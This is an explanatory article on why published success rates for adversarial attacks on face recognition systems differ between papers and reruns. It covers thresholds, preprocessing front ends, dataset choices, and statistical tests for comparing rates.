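# Reproducing attack success rates in face recognition across codebases and datasets

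## How an attack on face recognition is scored

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and reports whether they show the same person. Phones, payment services and border agencies use it to check identity, and it can also identify people in social media pictures without their consent. Current systems rely on deep neural networks, which can give a wrong answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to a photograph. Researchers call such a change an adversarial attack and measure its strength by the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked photographs, or pairs of photographs, for which the recognizer gives the answer the attacker wanted.

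Published attack success rates are often high. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) reports an average of 85.90% over four widely used recognizers. But a second team running a published attack may get a very different figure. *DiffAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports figures that average 75.79% for the attack of the same name. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) reports 31.6% from running that attack's released code. The lower figure comes from a single rerun, by a team whose own attack is also in the comparison. Judging between these figures requires knowing how each photograph is counted as a success or a failure.

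### From photograph to decision

When a face recognizer receives a photograph, a detector finds the face and draws a box around it. Software then locates a few landmarks, typically five points on the eyes, nose and mouth, and aligns the face by rotating, scaling and shifting the picture until those points fall on fixed positions. The system crops the aligned face and resizes it to fit its neural network. Three of the four recognizers that attack papers usually test use 112 by 112 pixels, and the fourth, FaceNet, uses 160 by 160. Detection, alignment, cropping and resizing together form the front end. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same chain but puts cropping before alignment, and research code often leaves steps out.

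The network turns the small image into an embedding, a list of numbers. Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of photograph $x$. To compare photographs $a$ and $b$, the system computes their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{f(a)\cdot f(b)}{\|f(a)\|\,\|f(b)\|}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as their directions diverge. If it exceeds the verification threshold $\tau$, the system classifies the photographs as showing the same person. Researchers usually choose $\tau$ so that the system wrongly accepts 1% of impostor pairs (unaltered photographs of two different people), a false accept rate of 0.01.

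Some code measures distance instead of cosine similarity. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognizers, uses the squared distance $d$ between embeddings of length one, for which $d = 2 - 2\cos$. For FaceNet, two faces match if $d$ is below 1.159, which corresponds to a cosine similarity above about 0.42. An evaluator that used 1.159 as a cosine threshold would never declare a match, because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so every dodging attack would score 100%.

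Comparing two photographs in this way is called verification. Identification searches a gallery of known faces using the same embeddings, but most success rates in this literature are measured on verification.

### Dodging and impersonation

A dodging attack tries to stop a photograph from matching the person it shows. An impersonation attack tries to make it match another, chosen person. Let $x'_i$ be the $i$-th of $N$ attacked photographs, $r_i$ a reference photograph of the person it really shows, and $t_i$ a photograph of the person the attacker wants to pass for. Then

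$$\text{dodging rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\cos(x'_i, r_i) < \tau\right]$$

$$\text{impersonation rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\cos(x'_i, t_i) > \tau\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

The formulas don't specify which reference photograph to compare with the attacked one. For dodging, Yang and colleagues start from pairs of photographs of the same person. Parlayıcı and colleagues mostly compare the attacked photograph with its own unaltered original, so the similarity starts at exactly 1 and the attack has to lower it further. They also count a photograph as dodged if the detector finds no face in it. Dodging rates can therefore differ even when the attack is the same.

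The threshold matters at least as much. For example, the five invented similarity scores 0.12, 0.21, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.52 can be read first as results from a dodging test, then from an impersonation test.

| Threshold | Scores below | Dodging rate | Scores above | Impersonation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 40% | 3 | 60% |
| 0.30 | 3 | 60% | 2 | 40% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 80% | 1 | 20% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.40 on the same images doubles the dodging rate and cuts the impersonation rate to a third. A threshold that is too low for the recognizer therefore overstates impersonation success and understates dodging success.

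The two rates add up to 100% here only because the example uses the same scores for both. In a real test, the dodging score comes from comparing the photograph with its subject, and the impersonation score comes from comparing it with someone else, so one photograph can match both people. In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that, on recognizers the attacker could not inspect, most photographs that succeeded at impersonation failed to dodge.

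That finding is a problem for privacy research. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) notes that impersonation suits someone trying to unlock another person's phone, while dodging can also serve people who want to escape excessive surveillance. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, and Sun and colleagues both present their attacks as privacy protection but score them on impersonation, where one would expect dodging rates. Under that scoring, a photograph counts as protected once the recognizer matches it to a chosen stranger, even though it may still match its owner.

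Impersonation success rates are also above zero before any attack. Hu and colleagues compared unaltered photographs with the people to be impersonated, and 0.60% to 12.68% counted as successes, depending on the recognizer and the dataset. The highest rate was for a recognizer called MobileFace, so an attack that reached 15% in that test would have added only about 2 percentage points. With a false accept rate of 1%, one might expect a figure near 1%. The excess could come from the particular faces chosen as targets or from a threshold that does not fit the images, but the table alone is not enough to tell which.

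### Surrogates and targets

An attacker who can inspect a recognizer's structure, parameters and gradients can tune the altered photograph directly against it. This is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack those internals are hidden. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, consider this closer to real conditions, where attackers often compute the change on a surrogate model they can inspect and hope that it carries over to the target model. (The word "target" does double duty in this field: the target model is the recognizer under attack, the target identity is the person to impersonate.)

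An attack succeeds much less often on recognizers other than the one it was computed on. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2022) reports an impersonation attack computed on a recognizer called IR152, which succeeded on IR152 itself in 100% of 1,000 pairs. The same attack's success rate was 28.8% on IRSE50, 8.8% on FaceNet and 5.2% on MobileFace. A success rate therefore means very little without the names of the surrogate (the model used to compute the attack) and the target (the model attacked).

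These four recognizers have become the customary test set. Researchers usually use leave-one-out testing, in which they compute the attack on three recognizers (the surrogates), score it on the fourth, and repeat until each has been the target model once. To attack all three surrogates at once, Sun and colleagues average a loss over them, $1 - \cos$ between the altered face and the target identity, so that the optimiser favours changes that work on all three. They hope such changes exploit something the fourth shares.

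The headline success rate is then an average, and it depends on which models and datasets are included. On the CelebA-HQ dataset, Sun and colleagues report 92.00% against IRSE50, 63.13% against IR152, 64.67% against FaceNet and 83.35% against MobileFace. These four results average 75.79%, the figure used in the comparison with the rerun. Their headline average is 77.88% because it also includes four results from a second dataset. Averages can hide much wider spreads than this one. In tests by Hu and colleagues, an older attack, MI-FGSM, impersonated the target in 45.85% of cases on MobileFace and 2.58% on FaceNet, where unaltered photographs already scored 1.08%.

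### How an attack changes the picture

MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They developed it for general image classifiers, and Yang and colleagues adapted it to faces. For dodging, the attack computes how the distance $D$ between the embeddings of the altered photograph and the reference would respond to a small change in each pixel. That response is the gradient. The attack then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the distance, and repeats:

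$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla D(x'_k, r)}{\|\nabla D(x'_k, r)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{k+1} = x'_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

Here $k$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier gradients the attack carries forward. This carry-over, called momentum, keeps the search from settling on a change that only works on the surrogate. On ordinary object photographs, with one surrogate, Dong and colleagues raised the success rate on an unseen classifier from 22.8% to 48.8% by adding momentum. The success rate on the surrogate was 100% with or without it. For impersonation, the attack steps the other way, towards the target identity.

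The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, caps the change to any one pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each value move by at most 16 levels. Dong and colleagues divide the budget by the number of steps to get the step size, so the total change cannot exceed the budget. Other implementations take larger steps and clip the pixel values back into the allowed range after each step.

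Makeup-transfer attacks have no such cap, so the change can be large as long as it looks like makeup. AMT-GAN, by Hu and colleagues, trains an image generator to apply the makeup from a reference photograph of another person to a plain face. The training objective rewards both a natural look and similarity to the target identity on the surrogates. DiffAM has the same aim but uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. It first removes the makeup from the reference photograph to learn how a made-up face differs from a bare one, then applies that difference to the face it should protect.

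Repeating such an attack therefore requires the trained generator, the photographs of the target identities and the makeup references, as well as the budget and step count. The references seem to matter least, since Sun and colleagues tried five and got average success rates between 76.01% and 79.06%.

### The photographs

Four datasets recur in this work. The sizes given below for LFW (Labelled Faces in the Wild) and CelebA-HQ come from the survey by Wang and colleagues, the size for FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ) from *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), and the size for the makeup dataset LADN from *LADN* (2019).

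| Dataset | Photographs | Character |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | 13,233, of 5,749 people | 250 by 250 pixels; faces in everyday conditions |
| CelebA-HQ | 30,000 | 1,024 by 1,024 pixels; celebrities |
| FFHQ | 70,000 | 1,024 by 1,024 pixels; from Flickr, with more variety in age, ethnicity and background than CelebA-HQ |
| LADN | 635 | 333 faces without makeup and 302 with; frontal views only |

Attack papers rarely use a whole dataset. Hu and colleagues test on 1,000 CelebA-HQ photographs and 332 of LADN's plain faces, and split each set into four groups with one target identity per group. Sun and colleagues do the same. An impersonation success rate based on 1,000 photographs therefore covers only four targets, and choosing a different four could change it. FFHQ has no identity labels, so a researcher cannot look up a second photograph of the same person and has to score dodging against the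 original picture.

### Three meanings of reproduction

"The result did not reproduce" can describe three different experiments.

In the first, a team runs the original code on the original photographs and checks whether it gets the original number. The DiffAM rerun is close to this, because Parlayıcı and colleagues used the released code with the settings given in its instructions, though with some changes to the release. If the numbers do not match, something differs between the two runs, such as a file, a setting, a software version or the evaluator, and the cause may be in either run.

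In the second, a team rewrites the attack from its published description. This tests whether the description is sufficient, but it also makes it easy to change the attack without saying so. Croft and colleagues, for instance, rebuilt two attacks to work on photographs of any size. They reduced a third from several surrogate models to one, and their printed formula for the momentum attack omits the division by gradient size that Dong and colleagues include. These choices may be reasonable for their purpose, but the resulting rates are for variants of the attacks, so a mismatch with the original papers would not show that either team was wrong.

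Readers cannot always tell which of these experiments a table reports. Parlayıcı and colleagues point out that two papers report results for AMT-GAN on CelebA-HQ at the same nominal thresholds, but their figures differ by up to 23.7 percentage points on a single recognizer. The AMT-GAN figures in one of them, the DiffAM paper, match those of Hu and colleagues to two decimal places and appear to be copied. If so, the match does not confirm the original result, and the only new measurement is in the other paper, whose figures differ from the original.

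The third experiment runs a working attack on new photographs. A different success rate does not indicate a mistake, because the rate depends on the photographs as well as the attack. Suppose an attack raises every similarity to the target identity by 0.20 and the threshold is 0.30. A pair that starts at 0.12 passes, but a pair that starts at 0.08 fails. A dataset with a larger share of pairs that start below 0.10 will therefore give a lower success rate, even if the code is correct.

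Shifts of this kind appear within single papers, where one team ran all the experiments. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* reports that the attack computed on IR152 reaches 5.2% against MobileFace on pairs from LFW and 11.3% on 1,000 pairs from CelebA-HQ. Hu and colleagues report that TIP-IM, a pixel-noise attack, scores 40.74% against FaceNet on CelebA-HQ and 63.50% on LADN. Against MobileFace, its rate is about two points lower on LADN than on CelebA-HQ, so no fixed correction can convert a rate on one dataset into a rate on another.

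People outside the laboratory mostly need an answer to the third question. A payment service that assesses its own security has its own customers and cameras, and if a faulty rerun produces a low rate, the service may dismiss an attack that would work. Hu and colleagues observe that people who alter photographs before posting them do not know which network a tracker runs. A high rate measured on celebrity portraits may lead these people to post pictures that still identify them.

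## Establishing what the published number measured

A published attack success rate comes from one run with particular photographs, model files and rules for counting successes. Papers seldom give all of these, and the released code often contains choices that the paper leaves out. Writing the protocol down before running anything helps prevent the temptation to change settings until a rerun matches the published number. A match reached that way may only mean that two errors cancel.

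### Working back from one number

It is easier to start from a single cell of the published table, such as the rate for AMT-GAN against MobileFace on CelebA-HQ, than from the headline average. The reader finds the line of code that prints the rate and works backwards to the comparison with the threshold, the two embeddings, the image that entered the network, and the files on disk. Starting from the installation instructions is riskier, because one repository can process photographs in several ways before scoring them. Parlayıcı and colleagues found two in the code for a 2025 attack by Salar and others. The impersonation script crops each photograph to the detector's box, while the dodging script resizes the whole photograph. A reader who saw only the first script would probably score dodging with the wrong preprocessing.

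Code also changes after publication, and a repository's newest commit, or saved version, may be years newer than the paper. Adv-Makeup, an attack that adds eye shadow to the face, appeared in 2021, but the version of the code that Parlayıcı and colleagues read dates from December 2022. A reader should record which commit they run and check the history for changes since the paper. Default settings can also differ from those behind the published number. The DiffAM release uses one makeup reference by default, but the published rates average over five.

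A recognizer's name is not enough to identify it, because a name like "IR152" refers to a network design, and two networks of the same design can give different similarities if they were trained differently. Attack papers tend to reuse trained files from earlier papers. According to AMT-GAN's instructions, its recognizers come from Adv-Makeup, and the instructions for GIFT, a 2024 attack, refer the reader to AMT-GAN. Two teams can check whether they have the same file by comparing checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents).

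It is harder to establish which photographs were used. *Adv-CPG* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) describes a portrait generator with a built-in impersonation attack. Wang and colleagues draw 1,000 photographs of different people from each of CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, but do not explain how they told people apart in FFHQ, which has no identity labels. They split each set into five groups of 200 pairs and select "5 images for each group", which could mean five target photographs in all or five per group. The choice of target photograph matters as well as the person. Sun and colleagues compute their attack with one photograph of the target identity and score it with another.

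Part of the front end may run before the released code does. Adv-Makeup's evaluation code only resizes the whole image, but its folder names show that someone had already aligned the photographs with another program. Running the same code on unaligned photographs would therefore change the front end.

For dodging, the record also needs to state which reference photographs the attacked image was compared with. Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same MI-FGSM images of 142 people in three ways, each time setting the threshold for a false accept rate of 1%. The dodging rate was 74.7% when they compared each image with its own unaltered original, 67.1% when they averaged the similarity over the person's other photographs, and 92.1% when a match with any one of those other photographs counted as recognition. The last rate is the highest, even though each image had to evade up to nine photographs,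 because a stranger also gets up to nine chances to match. The team therefore had to raise the threshold to keep false accepts at 1%, which made dodging easier. These figures all come from one team and cover one front end.

If an attack has a perturbation budget, a reader can use it to check whether they have the right originals. No pixel in the attacked photograph should differ from the original by more than the budget. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran this check on their own CelebA-HQ files, which had a budget of 16/255. They had first used the wrong method, bicubic resizing, to shrink the originals from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side. The largest difference was 53/255, and 598 of 600 photographs exceeded the budget. When they used bilinear resizing instead, the largest difference was 16/255. The check does not work for makeup attacks, which have no budget.

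### Which photographs count

The usual denominator for attack success rate, according to Wang and colleagues' survey of physical attacks, is the total number of adversarial examples, which the Adv-CPG paper also uses. *Sibling-Attack* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2023) divides by the total number of comparisons, using 1,000 random pairs of different people from each dataset. These denominators include pairs that the recognizer got wrong before the attack, such as two strangers it matched.

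Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, avoid this by keeping only the inputs that every system under comparison handles correctly before the attack. They study image classifiers and systems that answer questions about pictures, but the same rule can be applied to face recognition. An impersonation test would keep the different-person pairs that all the recognizers reject before the attack, and a dodging test would keep the same-person pairs that they all accept. However, adding a recognizer to the comparison can change the set of pairs, and therefore every rate in the table.

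Evaluations may also differ in how they count photographs in which the detector finds no face. Parlayıcı and colleagues count them as successful dodges on the grounds that a system that cannot find a face cannot match it. That seems right for someone hiding from a tracker, but for impersonation the same photograph should count as a failure, because a phone that finds no face stays locked. Other evaluators may drop the photograph or use the whole image instead. An evaluation that always resizes the whole photograph has no detector, so this problem does not arise.

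Suppose a dodging test has 1,000 pairs, each made of two photographs of one person. Before the attack, the recognizer matches 900 pairs and misses 100. The invented results after the attack are:

| After the attack | Matched before | Missed before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No face detected | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Similarity below the threshold | 470 | 90 | 560 |
| Still matched | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

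These counts support six different success rates:

| Undetected faces | All pairs | Only pairs matched before |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 600/1,000 = 60.0% | 500/900 = 55.6% |
| Left out | 560/960 = 58.3% | 470/870 = 54.0% |
| Count as failures | 560/1,000 = 56.0% | 470/900 = 52.2% |

A team that obtained 52.2% where the paper reports 60.0% might still have reproduced every image exactly. If the test compared each photograph with its own original, no pair could be wrong before the attack, so the two columns would be identical.

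Readers can sometimes roughly correct a published impersonation rate for pairs that matched before the attack. In the Adv-CPG table, 13.27% of unaltered CelebA-HQ photographs already match their targets on MobileFace, and AMT-GAN raises the rate to 47.95%. If every pair that matched before the attack still matched after it, the attack succeeded on (47.95 − 13.27)/(100 − 13.27), or 40.0%, of the remaining pairs. Confirming that assumption would require the scores for individual pairs.

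An attack can also fail to start because its first gradient is exactly zero, which leaves it no direction to move in. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that this happened to MI-FGSM on 1.3% of images for IR152. They counted those images as failures, and dropping them would have raised the success rate slightly.

### Thirteen evaluation protocols

Parlayıcı and colleagues traced the evaluation of thirteen attacks from 2021 to 2026 in this way. They used released code where they could, and they list the commit for each repository and often the file and line. For ten attacks, they read the evaluation code. GIFT and TCA² were released with attack code but no evaluation script, so the survey lists the front end used in the attack code, which may differ from the one used to measure the published rates. Adv-CPG had no released code, so its entry is based on the paper.

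| Front end | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Detects and aligns the face | TIP-IM |
| Crops to the detector's box | AMT-GAN, CLIP2Protect, Salar and others, Protego |
| Resizes the whole image | Adv-Makeup, DiffAM, Adv-Diffusion, DiffPrivate, DiffProtect |
| Resizes the whole image, from attack code only | GIFT, TCA² |
| Not documented | Adv-CPG |

Despite these differences, ten of the thirteen use the same table of four thresholds, one for each recognizer. The earliest dated copy is in Adv-Makeup's code. Seven later repositories contain the same values to six decimal places, and the GIFT and Adv-CPG papers quote them. TIP-IM and DiffPrivate use their own thresholds. Protego needs none because it measures how often a search retrieves the right person. None of the papers that share the table explains how the values were obtained.

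The survey concludes that, of the evaluations that could be read, only TIP-IM's aligns faces. This finding concerns what the code does, not whether the photographs were already aligned. Adv-Makeup's were, and the name of DiffProtect's default folder suggests that its photographs were too.

One team did the whole survey, in a paper that argues these protocols are faulty. Still, anyone can check most entries against the commits, and the team also criticizes its own earlier attack, which it evaluated with whole images and the same four thresholds. The Adv-CPG entry agrees with the Adv-CPG paper, which lists the thresholds but does not describe how photographs reach the recognizer.

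CLIP2Protect, a text-guided makeup attack, shows why the record should describe the saved file separately. The code crops the generated picture to the detector's box and scores the crop, but two lines later it saves the uncropped picture as the protected photograph. The published rate was therefore measured on an image that the user never posts. Anyone who resizes the whole saved files will test a different input from the original team, even with the right model and threshold. Parlayıcı and colleagues do not measure how much this changes the rate. To reproduce the published figure, a reader would have to score the crop inside the program or crop the saved picture to the same box.

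### One attack in two tables

The conflicting AMT-GAN results come from the DiffAM paper by Sun and colleagues and the Adv-CPG paper by Wang and colleagues. Both report impersonation rates from leave-one-out tests on CelebA-HQ at a nominal false accept rate of 1%, and also test unaltered photographs. Figures below are percentages, except in the last column, where they are percentage points.

| Recognizer | Unaltered, DiffAM paper | Unaltered, Adv-CPG paper | AMT-GAN, DiffAM paper | AMT-GAN, Adv-CPG paper | AMT-GAN difference |
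|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 3.80 | 4.64 | 35.13 | 12.09 | 23.04 |
| IRSE50 | 7.29 | 5.74 | 76.96 | 53.26 | 23.70 |
| FaceNet | 1.08 | 1.06 | 16.62 | 4.87 | 11.75 |
| MobileFace | 12.68 | 13.27 | 50.71 | 47.95 | 2.76 |

The Adv-CPG paper prints four thresholds: 0.167 for IR152, 0.241 for IRSE50, 0.409 for FaceNet and 0.302 for MobileFace. Sun and colleagues' paper gives only the false accept rate, and the threshold values are in their code. Parlayıcı and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that both papers quote the same four thresholds.

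A difference in thresholds is an unlikely explanation for the gap. It would also have shifted the rates for unaltered photographs, which differ by at most 1.55 points. The other attacks are also evidence against it. Five of the eight attacks that appear in both tables agree to within 4.3 points on every recognizer. Changing a threshold also could not raise some impersonation rates and lower others, yet MI-FGSM and PGD, a similar attack without momentum, score 13 to 26 points higher in the Adv-CPG paper, while AMT-GAN scores 3 to 24 points lower.

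The two teams probably ran those three attacks with different settings or files. Different front ends could also contribute, since they need not affect all attacks equally, and there is no Adv-CPG code to check. The target identities may differ too, but that would probably affect more of the rows.

Like the AMT-GAN rates in the DiffAM paper, the Adv-CPG paper's image-quality scores for DiffAM look copied. They are identical to those of Sun and colleagues on all three measures, to as many as four decimal places. The Adv-CPG paper's success rates for DiffAM differ from theirs, which suggests a new run. Anyone counting independent measurements therefore has to compare the papers column by column.

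The headline averages overstate the disagreement over AMT-GAN. DiffAM reports 52.84% and Adv-CPG reports 29.60%, a gap of 23.2 points, but DiffAM averages CelebA-HQ with LADN, while Adv-CPG averages it with FFHQ. On CelebA-HQ alone, the averages are 44.86% and 29.54%, so about a third of the gap comes from the different second datasets.

Anyone reproducing AMT-GAN should aim for the protocol of Hu and colleagues, whose CelebA-HQ figures also appear in the DiffAM paper. The Adv-CPG row is better treated as a second run with unknown settings. A rerun that reached 53% on IRSE50 would nearly match that row but miss Hu and colleagues' figure by 24 points.

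### A protocol record

The record below has columns for the original run, the rerun and the evidence, which is coded by letter: C for evaluation code, A for attack code only, P for the paper, E for a message from the authors and U for unknown. Any item marked U could cause a later gap between the original and rerun results. Where the paper and code disagree, the record should include both values.

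| Item | What to write down | Original | Evidence | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | Rate, table cell, dodging or impersonation | | | |
| Code | Repository, commit, settings changed from the defaults | | | |
| Surrogate models | Names, weight files, checksums | | | |
| Target model | Name, weight file, checksum | | | |
| Photographs | Dataset version, file list, number | | | |
| Pairing | Which photographs go together, and in what groups | | | |
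| Target identities | Photographs used to compute the attack and to score it | | | |
| Front end | Detector, crop, alignment, resizing method, pixel scaling, any earlier processing | | | |
| Scored image | Picture in memory or saved file, cropped or whole | | | |
| Threshold | Value for each model, similarity or distance, false accept rate, impostor pairs | | | |
| Reference photograph | Own original, another photograph or several, and the matching rule | | | |
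| Attack settings | Budget, step size, number of steps, random seed, makeup references | | | |
| Pairs already wrong | Kept or removed, and the rate on unaltered photographs | | | |
| Undetected faces | Number, and whether success, failure or left out | | | |
| Failed or missing images | Number, and how the evaluator counts them | | | |
| Average | Models, datasets, targets and makeup references it covers | | | |

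## Checking that the difference exceeds chance and rerun variation

A correct rerun can still produce a different success rate from the published one. The photographs in a test are a sample, and a different sample would give a somewhat different rate. The attack may also produce different images when the same code runs twice. Both effects are worth estimating before looking for a bug.

### Sampling error in a single rate

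Suppose an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $N$ photographs drawn independently from a larger population. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the population's true rate, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

and the usual 95% interval runs from $p - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ to $p + 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. For a rate of 50%, the interval is 40.2% to 59.8% on 100 photographs and 46.9% to 53.1% on 1,000. Ten times as many photographs make it only about three times narrower, because $N$ sits under a square root.

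Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for tests of language models, and the arithmetic is the same for any test scored as success or failure. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using it on fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at the extremes. If an attack succeeds on 0 of 100 photographs, it gives an interval of zero width. They recommend the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to 3.7% in that case and is available in standard statistics software. If the attack succeeds on 50 of 100 photographs, the two intervals are almost identical.

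### Why four models do not give four times the data

Scoring 100 photographs on four recognizers produces 400 outcomes, and entering $N = 400$ in the formula gives a margin of 4.9 points at a rate of 50%. That margin is probably too small. A face that is hard to disguise from one recognizer tends to be hard to disguise from the others, so three more outcomes for the same face add less information than one outcome each for three new faces.

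The standard correction divides the number of outcomes by a design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of outcomes per photograph and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies it to exam questions grouped by subject. With four models and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 400 outcomes count as 160 independent ones and the margin is 7.7 points. With a correlation of 1, they count as 100 and the margin returns to 9.8 points. Miller found that ignoring such grouping on one reading-comprehension test made the standard error about a third of its correct size.

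The DiffAM rerun by Parlayıcı and colleagues is a more extreme case. Its 31.6% success rate pools 1,600 outcomes from only 100 photographs, each scored for four target identities on four recognizers. The margin of error is 2.3 points if the outcomes are all independent and 9.1 points if each photograph counts only once. Neither margin accounts for a different choice of recognizers or target identities, because they were not a random sample.

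A similar problem arises when one photograph appears in many pairs. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated two equally accurate matching algorithms on 50 people with five pictures each. Intervals computed as if every pair were independent were so narrow that one algorithm wrongly appeared worse.

### When only the published percentage is available

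If the original team released only a percentage, the comparison is unpaired. The standard error of the gap combines those of the two rates:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{gap}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

Suppose a paper reports a success rate of 55% on 1,000 photographs and a rerun gives 50%. If the rerun used 100 photographs, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of 10.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the rerun used 1,000, the margin is 4.4 points and the interval for the difference just excludes zero. The separate intervals for the two rates still overlap in that case, so checking for overlap is not a reliable test.

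The two published sets of AMT-GAN results on CelebA-HQ can be compared in this way, as each rests on 1,000 photographs.

| Recognizer | Gap between the two papers (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 23.0 | 3.6 |
| IRSE50 | 23.7 | 4.1 |
| FaceNet | 11.8 | 2.7 |
| MobileFace | 2.8 | 4.4 |

Sampling error could explain the gap on MobileFace but not the other three gaps. It could also explain all four differences between the papers' rates for unaltered photographs. DiffAM's published rate is 75.79%, which is 44.2 points above the rerun's 31.6%. The margin of error is about 9.5 points even if each photograph counts only once, so sampling error can't plausibly explain that gap.

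### When both evaluators can score the same files

An unpaired comparison discards information if both teams used the same photographs. Faces that are hard to attack lower both success rates, so the difference between the rates varies less than the unpaired formula assumes. A team that has both outcomes for each photograph can make a paired comparison instead.

Suppose the original evaluator and the rerun's evaluator both score the same 200 attacked files, with these invented results:

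| | Rerun: success | Rerun: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: success | 90 | 16 | 106 |
| Original: failure | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 94 | 106 | 200 |

The rates are 53% and 47%. An unpaired comparison gives a gap of 6 points with a margin of 9.8, which looks like chance. McNemar's test uses only the 20 photographs on which the evaluators disagree. If neither evaluator were stricter overall, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses split 16 to 4 or more unevenly only 1.2% of the time, so the difference is probably not chance. The paired margin for the gap is

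$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/N}}{N}$$

where $b = 16$ and $c = 4$ are the two kinds of disagreement. It comes to 4.3 points, less than half the unpaired margin.

The 1.2% comes from the exact version of the test, which Parlayıcı and colleagues also use. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider that version too cautious and prefer the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.7% here. The choice matters only in borderline cases. Opening the 20 files is more useful than either figure because it may show what the evaluators do differently.

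McNemar's test handles one recognizer at a time. For an average over several, a bootstrap over photographs is more convenient:

1. Draw 200 photographs at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each photograph drawn, keep all its outcomes together, on every recognizer and under both evaluators.
3. Compute the gap between the two average rates.
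4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Keeping the outcomes together when resampling preserves the correlation between models, so the calculation needs no design effect. If the test includes several photographs of each person, the bootstrap should resample people rather than photographs. When the success rate is near 0%, the bootstrap has the same weakness as the simple formula, because every resample of 100 failures is also 100 failures. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small samples.

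### What an average over four models can hide

Parlayıcı and colleagues scored their own attack, which gives some pixels a larger budget than others, first on whole resized photographs and then on aligned face crops. The average dodging rate was 6.9 points lower on the aligned crops. The rate fell by about 19 points on IR152 (inferred from the average), 11.1 on IRSE50 and 1.4 on FaceNet, but it rose by 4.1 on MobileFace, so a test on MobileFace alone would have shown the opposite effect.

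An average can also match when the individual rates do not. In the same paper, switching between two ways of scaling pixel values changed the rates on individual recognizers by up to 25 points, but these shifts largely cancelled out in the four-model average. A rerun that reproduces only the average could therefore have the wrong preprocessing for every model.

Each recognizer needs its own comparison, but running four tests makes a false positive more likely. If the tests were independent and there were no real differences, at least one result would still be significant at the 5% level about 19% of the time. A simple remedy is to test each comparison at the 1.25% level.

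### How much the same attack varies between runs

Sampling error concerns the choice of photographs. Even on identical photographs, a second run of the attack can give a different rate, and Parlayıcı and colleagues report three measurements of this:

- When they repeated some configurations of one experiment, the counts differed by 0 to 2 photographs in 300, or at most 0.7 points.
- When they ran another experiment at two computing providers with different software versions, rates moved by up to 6.3 points, or 19 photographs in 300. The direction of every effect they were testing stayed the same.
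- The DiffAM code scored 53.0% against IRSE50 on one machine and 49.0% on another, using 100 test photographs.

They treat the last difference as a bound on how closely anyone can reproduce such an attack, but two runs can't establish a bound because a third might have differed more.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and the order they combine them in can depend on the hardware, the software version and what else is running. The resulting errors are usually tiny. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) repeated the training computation of a small network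 on two types of GPU and found differences of at most about one millionth.

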